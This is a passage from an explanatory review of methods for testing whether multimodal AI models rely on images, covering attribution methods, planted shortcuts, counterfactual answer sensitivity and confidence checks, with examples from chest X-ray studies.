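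A test for hidden weakness needs different reference models. Researchers could train some models on scrambled sound, so that they process sound badly, and others on normal sound, then check whether removing the other inputs distinguishes the two groups. Suh and colleagues' robot policies with and without proprioception come close to this, but they included only two pairs.

Hasić and colleagues' two models for classifying digits show why a test needs both kinds of reference model. The table gives the percentage of inputs for which each method ranked the correct modality first. If we count "relies on the image" as a positive result, the columns give sensitivity and specificity.

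| Method | Classifier that uses the picture | Classifier that uses the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% |
| CMA | 100% | 100% |

MM-SHAP usually ranked the text first, even for the classifier that used the picture. A researcher who had tested MM-SHAP only on the other classifier would have thought it excellent. The figures come from 100 inputs to each classifier, so they don't show how well the methods work on other models.

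Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts, including a hospital marker on X-rays, and used CMA to flag inputs for which the model's reliance was unusual. At one threshold, CMA flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts, but gave false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets. Each group had at most 15 inputs, and with no false alarms in 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

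Finding a shortcut is harder for someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. When the model had a planted shortcut and participants had not been warned, the median rating was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. When participants had been warned, the median was 2 with the kind of explanation that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names, but the other medians were the same.

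Some of the methods also highlighted the hospital tag in models that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports, however, that explanations contain significant information about unknown shortcuts, so the problem may be how to extract it. Removing a whole input does not require a guess about what the shortcut is, but it shows only which input contains the shortcut.

A test can also miss a dependence that must exist. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test that masks the relevant part of an X-ray and counts an answer as grounded if it changes. By this measure, only 27 of 430 correct answers from a vision-only reference model were grounded. That model had no written evidence to use instead, so it may have used the rest of the X-ray or tended towards one answer. An answer that stays the same after masking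 is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the image.

### Checking an answer before acting on it

A hospital could compare a model's answers with and without the image before anyone acts on them. A common safeguard is to ask the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same, but Wu and colleagues found that wrong answers to yes/no questions can be just as consistent as right ones. Their alternative, Counterfactual Answer Sensitivity (CAS), repeats the question with no image, a black image, a noisy one and a blurred one. Among other things, it measures the change in

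margin = log *p*(model's answer) − log *p*(opposite answer)

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the real image. If the probability falls to 60% with a black image, the margin falls from 2.20 to 0.41. If the probability falls only to 88%, the margin is still 1.99. The model answers "yes" every time, but its confidence depends much more on the image in the first case.

Averaged over seven models and three benchmarks, CAS had an area under the curve of 0.736 for detecting wrong answers. The best method based on repeated sampling had 0.586, and chance is 0.5. A hospital that accepted errors in at most 10% of the answers it released could release 49.6% of all answers with CAS and 17.9% with the best sampling method. The advantage is less certain for individual models, since its 95% confidence interval included zero in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. CAS also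 must be trained on questions with known answers, and so far it works only for yes/no questions.

Checking only whether the answer stays the same when the image is removed scored 0.538, barely better than chance. The answers that CAS rated safest stayed the same more often (61.3%) than those it rated riskiest (51.0%). Withholding every unchanged answer would therefore be a poor rule. For example, a correct "no" about a rare disease may also be the best guess without a scan.

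The methods vary a lot in how much computation they need. CAS needs four extra runs per question. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, so it suits occasional audits better than routine use. Miah and colleagues' program checks whether a picture suits the question, but not whether the model uses it. Combined with their other checks, the program adds about 6% to the response time. Their 7.5% mirage rate is a share of all test inputs. Three quarters of those inputs had a wrong or blank picture, so 10% of the bad inputs got through.

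A model's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, corrupting two of the three inputs lowered Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, but lowered its average confidence only from 99.7% to 98.5%. In the chest X-ray study, Qwen3-VL-32B was more confident in correct answers that stayed the same under the mask (93.5%) than in those that changed (82.3%). Accepting only its most confident answers would favour those that depended least on the relevant part of the X-ray.

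Asking a model to check its own work has similar problems. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced a medical image with a similar one, a model still approved nearly three quarters of the wrong answers it had approved with the original image. It may have approved some of them again because the images were similar.

Even a model that depends on the image can give an answer that the image does not support. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) tested an older model, InstructBLIP, on 2,000 questions, half of which could not be answered from the image. Hiding the relevant part of the image lowered the model's confidence by 0.143 on average, while hiding a random area of the same size lowered it by only 0.026, so the model was using the relevant part. But the size of the drop distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones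 no better than chance (area under the curve 0.5004). A hospital would need a separate check of whether a scan can answer the question.
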